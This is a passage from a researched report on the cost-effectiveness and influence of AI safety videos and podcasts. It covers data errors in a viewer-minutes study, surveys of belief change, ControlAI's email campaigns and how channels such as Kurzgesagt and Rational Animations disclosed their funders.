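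One commenter, Nick, loved Rational Animations but was "gobsmacked" by the $4 million. He said he would rather fund AI in Context if 80,000 Hours could keep making videos even a tenth as good as its first for about $100,000 each. The second video cost about $174,000 and by December 2025 had about 30 percent as much watch time as the first. It got around 145 minutes of viewing per dollar, still nearly five times Rational Animations' average.

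### Errors in the data

Trazzi found the clearest mistake, which was in the estimate for his own TikTok account. On the day Abramovitch planned to publish, he asked Trazzi for viewing figures. Trazzi was away from his computer and could only give views, so Abramovitch estimated the minutes from the average length of a TikTok. Trazzi later counted 4.15 million viewer-minutes between mid-June and 10 September, about ten times the estimate.

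They also disagreed about what the account had cost. Trazzi wanted to count $8,000, for the four weeks he had worked on a Manifund grant at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch had used $24,000 and now thought it should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, paid or not. Trazzi accepted the $26,000. With the corrected minutes, the account got 160 minutes per dollar rather than 18, which would move it from last place to about fifth. TikTok clips look like poor value in the study mainly because of the error in the minutes.

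The figures for the Future of Life Institute podcast are even less reliable. Abramovitch had counted 17 million views from the institute's whole YouTube channel, but the $500,000 cost seemed to cover only the podcast. Trazzi counted about 1 million views for the podcast episodes. Around 12 million of the other views came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, which had probably needed large separate budgets. On Trazzi's count, the podcast got about 2 views per dollar instead of 35. Its minutes per dollar would fall by less, since podcast episodes are longer than the films, but 170 is almost certainly too high. Abramovitch acknowledged that he had used figures for the whole channel and said he had guessed more for this entry than for any other.

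Some podcasts pay YouTube to promote their episodes. Abramovitch didn't see this as a problem, because the advertising counts as a cost and brings in people who might not have found the episode. Chen thought more creators should perhaps try it. Counting these views is fair when the minutes come from a creator's records, but it badly overstates viewing time when they come from the script. By the study's figures, 3 cents buys a view of about 15 seconds. If the video is an hour-long podcast, the script counts that view as 20 minutes, so the podcast appears to get about 670 minutes per dollar when the true figure is 8.

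Trazzi suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. He thought that an episode with 20,000 views and only 50 likes, a rate of 0.25 percent, had probably bought most of its audience. The rate was about 4 percent for AI in Context's first video and nearly 6 percent for its second. Trazzi said that several podcasts in the study had suspiciously low rates, but didn't name them publicly.

These errors mostly affect the podcasts and the clips. The channels that sent their own records, such as AI in Context and AI Species, have more reliable figures and also rank at the top.

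### A survey at one venue

Miles's audience score of 12 came largely from an informal survey. Abramovitch and Chen had argued about whether to include Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews well-known people in AI and other fields. To settle it, Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name their favourite AI safety creators, or the ones they watched. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

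About 46 of the 50 respondents were at Mox, the San Francisco events space, or at a regular social event called Taco Tuesday. The other four were acquaintances who worked in AI safety. Abramovitch acknowledged that this overrepresented San Francisco and people already interested in the subject, but he thought the result was so lopsided that Miles's score should perhaps be even higher. Trazzi's simpler explanation was that people remember Miles's name because he was for years almost the only person making this kind of video and because he shows his face.

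The survey shows that Miles reached people who later became involved in AI safety, but it is much weaker evidence about his average viewer, which is what the score is supposed to measure. A channel could have influenced everyone at Mox and still have an audience made up mostly of people who watch one video and forget it. To learn about the average viewer, Abramovitch would have needed to sample Miles's viewers. If Miles scored 4 for audience, the same as Rational Animations, his original 380 QAVM per dollar would fall to about 126, just below the range for a good channel.

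Abramovitch also pointed out that much of Miles's audience comes from Computerphile, whose viewers tend to be young and keen on science and computing. This is better evidence for a high score, though it doesn't show that the score should be 12 rather than 6.

Abramovitch left Patel out of the study. Nobody in the survey had named him, and Abramovitch thought few of his videos were about AI safety. Chen disagreed, since he expected a few channels to account for most of the influence, and Patel's fans include heads of state and the heads of very large companies. Another commenter asked why Abramovitch hadn't included Patel and used the quality scores to adjust for these concerns. That would have been more consistent, and it would also have shown how much the results depend on the audience score, since a few heads of state could outweigh all other viewers.

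The other scores are just as sensitive to who sets them. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok account 0.1 overall, partly because most of it consisted of clips from other people's interviews. Trazzi first gave it 2.0, then halved his fidelity score after another commenter questioned it, which brought the total down to 1.0. He argued that his viewers were older and richer than TikTok's usual audience, and that most of the viewing came from clips longer than two minutes. Trazzi's minutes and scores give the account 160 QAVM per dollar, compared with 1.8 from Abramovitch's original figures. Correcting the minutes raises the result about ninefold, and replacing Abramovitch's scores with Trazzi's raises it another tenfold.

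Trazzi had an interest in the result, and Abramovitch wasn't neutral either. Before the study came out, Abramovitch had publicly criticised Trazzi's Manifund grant as wasteful. He denied adjusting the scores to make Trazzi look bad, and said he had planned the study before Trazzi asked for money. He invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and put in their own numbers.

80,000 Hours has had the same difficulty judging AI in Context. Its staff think an hour of video viewing could be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. This hundredfold range is wider than the gap in minutes per dollar between the best and worst channels in the study.

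### Is an hour worth thirty times as much as two minutes?

Abramovitch's formula treats every minute as equal, so one person watching for an hour counts the same as thirty people watching for two minutes each. Dickens thought this was far off because the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters much less than the first, and he suggested counting the logarithm of the time instead. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour in depth.

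Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. This implies that he values the hour at roughly 20 times the two minutes. So he thinks later minutes are worth less, but not by enough to abandon the simpler formula. He also asked when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long.

Spartz said his 40-minute video earned about $7 in advertising per thousand views and his 10-minute one about $4. The longer video was four times the length but earned less than twice as much per view, which supports Dickens. But Spartz also said that a view of a short clip earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long video, and that people who only make clips struggle to get their viewers to buy or join anything. That partly supports Abramovitch, but a view of a clip might last 30 seconds and a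 view of a long video ten minutes, in which case the simple formula would already predict a twentyfold difference.

Advertisers care about sales, and someone might need less persuading to buy a product than to change careers. We can't tell from viewing figures whether extra minutes lead people to do anything about AI. The choice between minutes and views most affects the ranking of TikTok clips, which do badly on minutes before the correction and extremely well on views. AI in Context and AI Species are near the top on either measure, and Rational Animations and Doom Debates are near the bottom.

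Nobody can apply Dickens's logarithm properly with public data, because YouTube doesn't reveal how many of a channel's views come from the same people. As a rough substitute, he proposed that if a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, the extra 90,000 should count as new people and the regular viewers should get less credit. This would favor channels with occasional hits over those with small, loyal audiences. Abramovitch was less worried about regular viewers, because he thought people often needed one to three years of exposure before making a big career change.

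### What would the next dollar buy?

The study measures the average return on money already spent. A donor needs to know what more money would add, and Abramovitch admitted that this was probably the better question. For example, the podcast Cognitive Revolution came third, but sponsors already cover its costs, so a donation might pay for extra episodes or just replace money it would have earned anyway.

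An average can also understate what a new grant would buy. Rational Animations spent part of its money on hiring and training a team and on building up subscribers. Its next video can use both, so it might get more than 30 minutes per dollar. But the studio may also have already made its most popular videos. The study gives one total per channel, and costs and minutes by year would be more useful to anyone considering a new grant.

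Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, thought the method was unfair to young channels. A new show has to spend money before it has an audience, and he hoped his would grow into a major influence on how people discuss AI. Dickens had ranked the show last, but he agreed that most of its expected value lay in the chance of it becoming popular. Abramovitch refused to include future growth because every creator would argue for a generous forecast. He preferred to give small grants, see what worked and then increase the funding.

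His refusal makes the ranking harder to manipulate, but the ranking still depends on when he counted the views, because videos keep gaining views after the spending stops. AI in Context's first video had about 4.5 million views when Abramovitch collected his data and 8.9 million three months later. Older channels have had years to gain views this way, so the study favours them over new channels that haven't had an immediate hit.

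AI in Context was an extreme case because its result depended on a single video. Dickens suggested treating channels with only a few videos more cautiously and expecting their next ones to be closer to average. Chana, who runs the channel's team at 80,000 Hours, also expected the next video to do worse, and it did, though it still did far better than most.

The study omits failed channels, as one commenter pointed out. If a donor gives three new channels equal funding, and one gets 150 minutes of viewing per dollar while the other two get almost none, the donor has bought about 50 minutes per dollar overall, but the study would include only the channel that got 150.

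### Figures since the study

The most complete new figures are for AI in Context. By December 2025, viewers had watched its first video for 1.4 million hours and its second for 419,000. 80,000 Hours put the cost at $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of viewing, including staff time. The two videos cost about $334,000 in total, which works out to about 327 minutes of viewing per dollar. That is close to the channel's September score because the first video's additional views were offset by a higher estimate of its cost and the addition of a second, less popular video. Both videos have gained more views since December, so the current figure should be a little higher.

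For other new projects, only view counts are available. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* gives no watch time for the first Frame Fellowship's 7 million views. Singh had also applied on Manifund for money to pay creators to make videos about AI safety, and projected that $55,000 would buy about 275 videos with 11 to 14 million views in total. That would be 200 to 255 views per dollar, similar to the figure for Trazzi's TikTok account. If people watched for 15 seconds on average, each dollar would buy 50 to 64 minutes of viewing. The view counts are forecasts by someone raising money, so the real results could easily be lower.

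In November 2026, the text of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* still listed Miles's figures as $1 million and 31.6 million minutes, more than a year after he had corrected both. Abramovitch had said he would update the spreadsheet as new data came in. He also planned to extend the method to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to compare communications with research and policy work. No such comparison seems to have appeared.

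A student at the University of California, Berkeley, applied on Manifund for $14,800 to replace some of the guesswork about quality with data. The student would hold eight viewing sessions with ten people each and record what the viewers understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would also score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos, using standards that four experts had reviewed.

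The sessions could have improved the fidelity scores by testing whether people understood a video, but they would have helped less with the audience scores. Students paid $40 an hour to watch a video in Berkeley aren't much like the people who find it on YouTube, and the pay gives them a good reason to stay until the end. The student doesn't seem to have published any results.

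## Did the videos change what viewers believed or did?

Some probably did, but the evidence is thin, and much of it concerns videos that the three main funders aren't known to have paid for. The best surveys of beliefs tested news reports and a few well-known YouTube clips. The clearest political result is that viewers of a small channel called Siliconversations sent about 2,000 emails to elected representatives. A few people say they work in AI safety because of Robert Miles, but we can't tell from that how many others there are.

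A video can achieve one of these results and do little for the others. A viewer may come to believe that AI could cause human extinction but never write to a politician, while another who already believed it may send an email without having learned anything.

### Before-and-after surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about threats to human survival, has tested whether media coverage changes people's minds. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the nonprofit's first study, by Alexia Georgiadis. In it, 500 paid participants from the United States and the Netherlands listed three events they thought could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Each person then read one article or watched one video about AI risk and answered again. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher the second time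 or added it to their list.

On average across items, 40 percent of participants became more aware, with a range of 26 to 64 percent. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

Three of the ten items were videos: a warning from Elon Musk, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's fears. None was by Miles or Rational Animations. Fifty people saw each item, so only 150 participants watched a video.

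The Observatory's follow-up study tested seven news items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Between about 30 and 52 percent became more aware, and items from outlets that participants trusted generally did better. Across both studies, longer videos had slightly more effect than shorter ones. This slightly supports Abramovitch's view that extra minutes matter, but the studies used only a handful of videos, and one CNN clip didn't fit the pattern.

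The Observatory's founder later gave a lower figure, an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22 percent, in the comments under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. That would mean about one person in five changed their mind about whether AI is an existential risk and stayed convinced. The figure is probably an estimate rather than a measurement, because the first study didn't check how long the effect lasted. Otto cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, and half of the immediate effect in the Observatory's two studies would be a little over 20 percent.

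The founder used this rate to estimate that the Observatory's media work had convinced about 1.8 million people, but warned that the audience figures might be too high. The same calculation for a Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views would give about 308,000 people. That number is unreliable because people who watch YouTube at home differ from paid participants in several ways.

### Would ordinary viewers react the same way?

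Participants had a reason to finish the article or video, while the average YouTube viewer watches about a third of a long explainer. Most participants were also new to the idea, since only about 7 percent of the Americans in the first study named AI as an extinction risk beforehand. People who choose to watch Miles are probably already more interested in AI, so his videos may change fewer minds. But they may also trust him more than a stranger would, which could make him more persuasive.

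The Observatory recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Peter Wildeford, who commented on the first study, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but that wouldn't make the participants behave like people who found the video themselves.

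A bigger problem is that neither study had a control group. Someone who has just watched a warning about AI may list it as a threat because it is fresh in their mind, or because they have guessed what the researchers want to hear. For the question about probability, the first study also counted anyone who lowered their estimate as showing "no effect". Vasco Grilo, another commenter, thought this hid possible harm. This way of counting would also make random changes look like persuasion, because increases counted as successes and decreases didn't count against them. The average estimate, which also rose, doesn't have this problem.

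Another survey found a much smaller effect. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, the research group AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. Without counterarguments, the average estimate of the risk rose by 1.3 percent, compared with 6.8 percentage points in the Observatory's first study. When counterarguments were included, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. Viewers who later hear the other side may therefore lose some of the concern that a video gave them. Results also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons.

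None of these surveys measured whether people changed their minds for good reasons, so a viewer persuaded by a flawed argument would count as a success. A 2025 Rational Animations video showed the universal approximation theorem, roughly the result that a large enough neural network can imitate any mathematical function, to support the claim that AI could learn any intellectual task. In the comments on *RA x ControlAI video*, readers objected that much simpler methods have the same property, so the theorem is little evidence of what AI will learn. The studio later accepted the criticism and called its use of the theorem an honest mistake.

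A better test would randomly assign people to watch a video either from a funded channel or on an unrelated subject, then question both groups again a few months later. That would cost very little compared with the $4.4 million that Rational Animations has received.

### Could the effect show up in national polls?

Public awareness of AI risk has risen since these channels began to grow. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly surveyed Americans on Prolific about extinction, and the share naming AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. It reached 34 percent in a 2026 survey, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory cautions that the method is rough and that some people don't take the questions seriously, so the trend is more informative than any single figure.

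Videos probably account for little of this increase. The Observatory suspects that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and heavy news coverage of AI systems misbehaving. The whole increase, 27 percentage points, would be about 70 million American adults if the survey represented the country. Rational Animations' videos on all subjects had at most 24 million views worldwide by September 2025. Even if each view had been a different American adult and 22 percent had stayed convinced, the studio would have added only about 2 points. An effect that small would be indistinguishable from sampling error in a survey of around 300 people.

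### Two thousand emails

Political action is easier to count than changes in belief. ControlAI, which wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), offers online tools for contacting politicians. Its page *Write to your representative* has a finished email for people to copy and send.

On 30 May 2025 Siliconversations released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which showed viewers how quickly they could email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. Trazzi (2025) reports in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views.

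Rational Animations had released its own video with ControlAI, *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025), four weeks earlier, on 2 May. By September it had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many as the Siliconversations video had when it reached 2,000 emails. Trazzi believed, from talking to people at ControlAI and the studio, that it had led to many fewer emails, but he gave no number. Fewer than 2,000 emails would be less than 0.15 per 100 views.

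Trazzi's comparison wasn't fair, because the two videos asked viewers for different things. Siliconversations devoted its whole video to emailing politicians and repeatedly asked viewers to do it. Rational Animations spent most of its video explaining how AI might become superintelligent. At the end, it asked viewers to visit ControlAI's website and "join the movement", according to the script in its *RA x ControlAI video*. A viewer who joined ControlAI's mailing list did what the studio asked but wouldn't be counted in the comparison.

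ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote the script for the Rational Animations video with Arthur Frost, one of the studio's writers. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, a long online text about the risk of extinction from AI, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback. The studio thanked ControlAI for the support that made the video possible, but didn't say how much it received. That support could be part of the roughly $1.2 million missing from the studio's known grants.

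The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) shows why ControlAI works with other people's channels. The videos on its own channel together had just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration in 2025, which may well be the Rational Animations video, had 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. Hank Green, who made that deal for SciShow, says he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

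Asking viewers to support one organisation also has a drawback. A commenter who helps run LessWrong thought the Rational Animations video should have ended with a general overview of what people can do about AI risk. The commenter distrusted some of ControlAI's campaigning, and feared that viewers who followed the studio's advice would feel used if they later came to distrust that campaigning too. The studio agreed that a general ending would probably have aged better. But it would probably also have led to fewer emails, since Trazzi attributes Siliconversations' success to its relentless focus on one request.

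### What did the emails achieve?

ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. In the same period, it published 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them. ControlAI has since reported over 195,000 messages. It gives only totals, so we can't tell how many messages came from the videos rather than from newsletters or other campaigning.

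These totals also make the Siliconversations result look less impressive. People who used ControlAI's tools sent an average of about five messages each. If that was true of Siliconversations' viewers, the 2,000 emails came from around 375 people, or about one for every 210 views. That's still a good response to a YouTube video, but it's much lower than 2.5 percent.

The best estimate of what such emails achieve is in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), which examines ControlAI's campaign to get British politicians to sign a statement on the dangers of superintelligence. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest. They estimate that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers brought in between five and ten of the 125 politicians who had signed by May 2026. Meetings with ControlAI's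 staff brought in most of the rest. About half of the politicians who attended a meeting and weren't already supporters signed afterward.

On those figures, it takes 1,000 to 2,000 emails to win one politician's signature. Siliconversations' 2,000 emails might therefore have won one or two signatures if they had all gone to British politicians. But the authors don't explain how they separated the effect of emails from that of meetings. An email might also make a politician more willing to accept a meeting, in which case the estimate would understate the effect of emails.

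Mass letter-writing has worked before. lgonza describes a campaign that Friends of the Earth started in 2005 for a British climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their members of parliament, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. ControlAI has had about 15 percent as many participants, spread over two countries, and its issue is much less familiar. Friends of the Earth also had over 100 other organisations in its coalition, so the law's passage can't be credited to the letters alone.

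Politicians' staff may discount emails that all use the same text, and a personal letter takes longer than 17 seconds to write. A funder that wants political influence might do better with a video that persuades 200 people to write in their own words than with one that persuades 2,000 to send a prewritten email.

Videos about extinction may not be the best way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't led to sustained public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which has found that the public worries less about AI causing extinction than about it taking jobs or damaging human relationships.

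An Oxford master's study of 1,200 Americans is more encouraging. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* found that frightening people and being credible did most to make AI seem risky, but support for regulation depended even more on explaining that regulation could work. This favours videos that cover solutions as well as dangers.

### Who joined the field because of a video?

The early grants to Miles and Rational Animations were partly meant to bring people into the field, so whether viewers went on to work in it would be a better test of those grants than emails.

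In Abramovitch's informal survey of about 50 people, three credited Miles with their careers in AI safety. Drew Spartz of AI Species wrote in a comment on the study that "a large chunk" of people in the field name Miles as their entry point. Trazzi said several people from AI safety organisations and training programmes had told him they discovered the subject through his podcast, The Inside View.

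These are anecdotes. Abramovitch didn't report how many of the 50 worked in AI safety, so we can't calculate what percentage the three represent. They don't confirm Habryka's guess in 2020 that Miles might have introduced more than 15 percent of newcomers to the field. People also like to tell presenters that their work mattered, and viewers who did nothing after watching a video rarely get in touch.

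Even so, a few careers would be enough to justify Miles's small grants. If those three people were the only ones he had brought into the field, the LTFF's $302,575 for his own work would come to about $101,000 each. It's very unlikely that Abramovitch met everyone Miles brought in, so the real cost per person is probably lower. But some of them might have joined anyway, since a student who enjoys videos about unsolved problems in computer science is fairly likely to come across AI safety somewhere else.

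The evidence for Rational Animations is even weaker. Abramovitch found that people mentioned Miles most often, followed by Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context. The studio may still have had an effect, but any recruits would have been hard to trace because Writer had promised not to steer viewers to LessWrong or the EA Forum.

A survey of people in the field could do better by asking what first interested them in it and what they think they would have done otherwise. Counting mentions of Miles would exaggerate his effect, since many people have several influences. It would also miss his most recent viewers, because a teenager who discovered his channel in 2024 may not apply for a research job until 2030.

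### Should funders count actions instead of minutes?

Abramovitch said donors really want a video to lead to deeper thought, a career change, a protest or a letter to the government. In a follow-up post a few days after the cost-effectiveness study, Trazzi argued that, if so, viewer-minutes were the wrong measure. He thought that if action was the aim, Siliconversations should be at the very top of the ranking, but the study hadn't included it.

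Trazzi proposed keeping the three quality scores from the QAVM formula but replacing minutes with successful calls to action:

Quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful actions per view

Multiplying views by actions per view gives the number of actions, so the views cancel out. For Siliconversations, that number is about 2,000 emails, adjusted for quality. This measure favors videos that lead viewers to act, but a video that asks for nothing scores zero even if it convinces a million people. It also counts an email that takes 17 seconds the same as a career change, unless the evaluator gives each kind of action its own value.

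Trazzi acknowledged part of this problem, calling his formula "a bit short-sighted" because a video may be the first step towards a career change that takes years, as Abramovitch had also pointed out. One commenter on the study went further, arguing that basically nobody acts because of any single video, even a good half-hour one. On this view, a short clip is useful because it leads YouTube or TikTok to recommend more videos about AI safety.

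Even when someone acts, it can be hard to tell which video prompted them. Trazzi said he learned about *AI 2027* by listening to Dwarkesh Patel's interview with two of the scenario's authors, reading the scenario, and then watching videos by Spartz and 80,000 Hours, each of which helped him understand it better. If he had then changed careers, a survey might have attributed the change only to the last video he saw, or counted it in full for every video.

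Trazzi preferred to compare videos that serve the same purpose. Short clips introduce people to the subject, focused videos like Siliconversations' get them to act, and technical podcasts inform people already in the field. A funder could then find the stage where the most people drop out and fund more videos for it. This would avoid comparing a TikTok clip with a three-hour interview, but the funder would still have to decide how much each stage is worth.

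He also wanted to give extra credit to original work. His example was *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd that had reached about 500,000 views on a budget he believed was under $20,000. He thought it would change a viewer's mind more than another video about *AI 2027*. He had no data for this, but the argument wasn't self-serving, since his own TikTok account would score badly for originality.

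Trazzi's formula doesn't account for what viewers would have done anyway. *Stop Chasing Views* defines a creator's impact as what viewers do that they wouldn't have done without the creator. Many of the people who emailed their representatives may already have been worried about AI and needed only a convenient tool. If so, Siliconversations would deserve credit for getting them to write, but not for their concern, which they may have picked up from Miles or Rational Animations years earlier.

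Another commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting how many mosquito nets a charity has handed out, when the aim is to prevent malaria. Health charities can rely on net counts because trials have shown how much illness a net prevents. Nobody has a similar figure for an hour spent watching Miles or Rational Animations, so a funder can only guess at the final result from either minutes or emails.

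Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. Trazzi suggested that 80,000 Hours report whether its career advice service got more traffic after Miles made a video about AI safety careers, and that ControlAI do the same for each of its collaborations. A separate web link for every video would make this possible, and a funder could require one as a condition of a grant. The links would show which videos led viewers to take a first step, but they wouldn't count people who came back months later by another route.

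## How did the channels tell viewers who funded them?

From what is known, Kurzgesagt told its viewers more about its funding than Robert Miles, Rational Animations or AI in Context did. It named Open Philanthropy beneath a video in 2022 and released a ten-minute video partly about its finances in 2023. Miles thanked the LTFF on a podcast. Rational Animations credited organisations it had worked with on particular videos, and AI in Context names 80,000 Hours, the charity that runs it. None of these acknowledgements includes the size of a grant.

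| Channel | Date | Where the notice appeared | Who it named | Money mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | Undated, after his first LTFF grant | Podcast interview | LTFF and Patreon supporters | None |
| Kurzgesagt | June 2022, during its first contract | Video description and website | Open Philanthropy | None |
| Kurzgesagt | March 2023, during its first contract | In the video | Open Philanthropy, Gates organisations and others | Shares of income |
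| Kurzgesagt | August 2024, after its last known contract award | Video description | Brilliant, a commercial sponsor | None |
| Rational Animations | 2022, after its first Open Philanthropy grants | Video description | Forethought Foundation | None |
| Rational Animations | May 2025, during its last known grant | Forum post with the script | ControlAI | None |
| AI in Context | July 2025, at its launch | Forum post | 80,000 Hours | None |
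| AI in Context | December 2025 | Forum post | 80,000 Hours | Cost of each video |

These examples are too few to show what each channel usually does. A channel that leaves a funder out of a forum post may name it in the end credits, so a funder's absence from the table isn't evidence that the channel hid it.

### Kurzgesagt

The clearest credit to Open Philanthropy is in the YouTube description of Kurzgesagt's *The Last Human* (2022), a video about how many people might still be born. Kurzgesagt released it six months into its first contract and wrote that it made the video "in partnership with the Open Philanthropy Project", an older version of the funder's name. The credit is near the top, just below a link to the sources, so many viewers could have seen it without opening the full description.

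"Partnership" could mean advice or research as well as money. Kurzgesagt was clearer in *The Last Human on Earth*, a page on its website about the same video, where it wrote that Open Philanthropy had "sponsored" the video because the two shared an interest in the far future. The video has more than 12 million views on YouTube, but probably only a tiny fraction of those viewers visited the website.

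The video itself may also have carried a notice. A LessWrong commenter wrote in *Kurzgesagt The Last Human Youtube* that the video made it apparent that Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, had supported it. The YouTube description doesn't credit the institute, so the commenter probably learned this from the video. The institute's support could have been research help rather than money.

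Kurzgesagt seems to have changed the video's description over time. A copy from when the video had about 166,000 views begins with a link to 80,000 Hours for people who wanted to learn about longtermism. A copy from when it had more than 12 million views credits Open Philanthropy but lacks that link, though the site that copied the description may have dropped the line. A credit could also be removed, so today's descriptions may not show everything earlier viewers saw.

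Viewers learned less about who was paying for translations. In a comment under the same video, Kurzgesagt announced channels in six more languages, said that translation took a lot of time and money, and asked viewers to help make it sustainable by spreading the word. It didn't mention that its contract with Open Philanthropy was partly for translations. The appeal may still have been sincere, since the contract lasted only two years and the new channels would need an audience after that.

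Kurzgesagt's video about superintelligence, *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024), had a different sponsor. In the description, the studio thanked Brilliant, a company that sells online courses, and offered viewers a free trial, but named no philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy's last known contract with the studio was 15 months old by then, and may have ended or covered other videos. This video is much more about AI risk than *The Last Human*, so it would be wrong to assume that Open Philanthropy paid for all of Kurzgesagt's videos about AI.

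### Had billionaires bought Kurzgesagt?

In December 2022 a YouTuber called thehatedone published a video attacking Kurzgesagt as "a major tool for propaganda of their billionaire sponsors". The YouTuber estimated that the studio had received $7 million from billionaires' funds, twice the estimated $3.5 million from Patreon supporters.

The $7 million figure is roughly right as the total awarded. Open Philanthropy's first two contracts came to about $5.8 million at the exchange rates it originally published, and the Gates Foundation had given $570,000 in 2015. The critic's sources included all three awards, so most of the figures came from the funders' own pages.

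Kurzgesagt replied in January 2023 that 65 percent of its income from 2020 to 2022 came from viewers, through its shop, Patreon and YouTube's advertising. Sponsorships and grants, including commercial ones, made up 24 percent. Kurzgesagt also said every deal it had signed ruled out editorial influence by the sponsor or donor. The critic then posted a further response.

Two months later the studio explained its funding to its whole audience in *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs* (2023), which has had about 5.4 million views. Kurzgesagt said that over the previous eight years, 40 percent of its income had come from its shop, 13 percent from YouTube advertising and 9 percent from Patreon. About 10 percent had come from institutions, with Open Philanthropy providing 5 percent of total income and Gates organisations 3 percent.

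On these figures, Patreon had brought in slightly more than the two philanthropies combined, whereas the critic said the philanthropies had given twice as much as Patreon. Both could be right if the critic counted money awarded and Kurzgesagt counted money received. If $3.5 million from Patreon was 9 percent of the studio's income, the total was about $39 million and Open Philanthropy's 5 percent was about $1.9 million. That is a third of the value of the first two contracts, which is plausible because the first contract still had nine months to run.

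The critic's comparison with Patreon leaves out the shop, which earned more than four times as much. But Kurzgesagt's eight-year average understates how important Open Philanthropy had recently become. Open Philanthropy's known contracts began only in December 2021, so its share of the studio's income since then must have been well above 5 percent. Open Philanthropy recommended another €1.6 million in May 2023, two months after the video came out, so the video's figure has been out of date since then.

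Kurzgesagt said that sponsors could suggest a broad topic, such as global health or climate change, but couldn't affect a video's details or conclusions. Outsiders can't check this against its contracts, which aren't public. The critic's funding figures don't show that a sponsor changed a script.

Funders can influence which subjects a channel covers even if the channel writes every script independently. Open Philanthropy paid for videos on subjects relevant to effective altruism and the long-run future, and Kurzgesagt would probably have made fewer of them without the money. The credit on *The Last Human* let viewers of that video take this influence into account.

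### Robert Miles

Miles named the LTFF in an interview on Spencer Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking. He said he was grateful to his Patreon supporters and to the fund, "who have given me a grant to produce my work". He didn't mention the amount in that passage.

He said his supporters' money helped viewers because it left him free to concentrate on quality, while channels that depend on views have to attract as many people as possible, as cable news does. Habryka had made much the same point when the fund first backed him.

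Miles talked publicly about the grant in the interview, but that doesn't show what viewers saw on his channel. His end credits and video descriptions would be better evidence.

Viewers wouldn't have learned about the Open Philanthropy and SFF money in the LTFF even if every video had credited the fund. Miles hadn't kept track of his grants, so he couldn't have given viewers an accurate total from memory. He published his estimate of about $300,000 in the comments on the cost-effectiveness study, where donors and other video makers were much more likely to see it than his usual audience.

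### Rational Animations

Rational Animations' known credits acknowledge help with particular videos. In the description of its 2022 video about *What We Owe the Future*, the studio thanked the Forethought Foundation for an advance copy of the book. The foundation, a research organisation led by the book's author, William MacAskill, had asked for a video timed to the book's launch. The studio said it was happy to help spread longtermist ideas.

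From this passage in the description, viewers could learn that the idea for the video came from the author's side, but not whether Forethought had paid anything. The passage also doesn't mention that Open Philanthropy had started funding the studio's animation the year before. A credit to Open Philanthropy could still have appeared elsewhere in the description or at the end of the video.

The same description invited viewers to donate to a fund for safeguarding the long-term future and linked to the studio's Patreon page. Knowing about a large grant could affect whether viewers choose to pay a few dollars a month. Some might give less because a foundation was already paying for the animation, while others might see the grant as a sign that the studio was worth supporting.

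The studio was clearer about its partner in May 2025, when it named ControlAI in the title of the forum post about their joint video. The video also ended by asking viewers to join ControlAI's campaign, which gave them a good clue to the group's interest in the subject.

Writer's posts about the studio as a whole seem to say less about funding. In May 2021, a month after the first grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, Writer introduced the channel in a post whose opening described plans for videos and fundraisers but didn't mention the grant. Rational Animations didn't name a funder when it offered its services to outside clients in 2024, and Writer's short forum biography doesn't name one either. Readers wouldn't normally expect a list of donors in an advertisement or a biography, so those two omissions mean very little.

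The studio wasn't secretive about money in general. Writer complained publicly about FTX, and the studio gave Abramovitch and Chen a total. But that total isn't broken down by funder, and both disclosures appeared on forums that Writer had promised not to push viewers towards.

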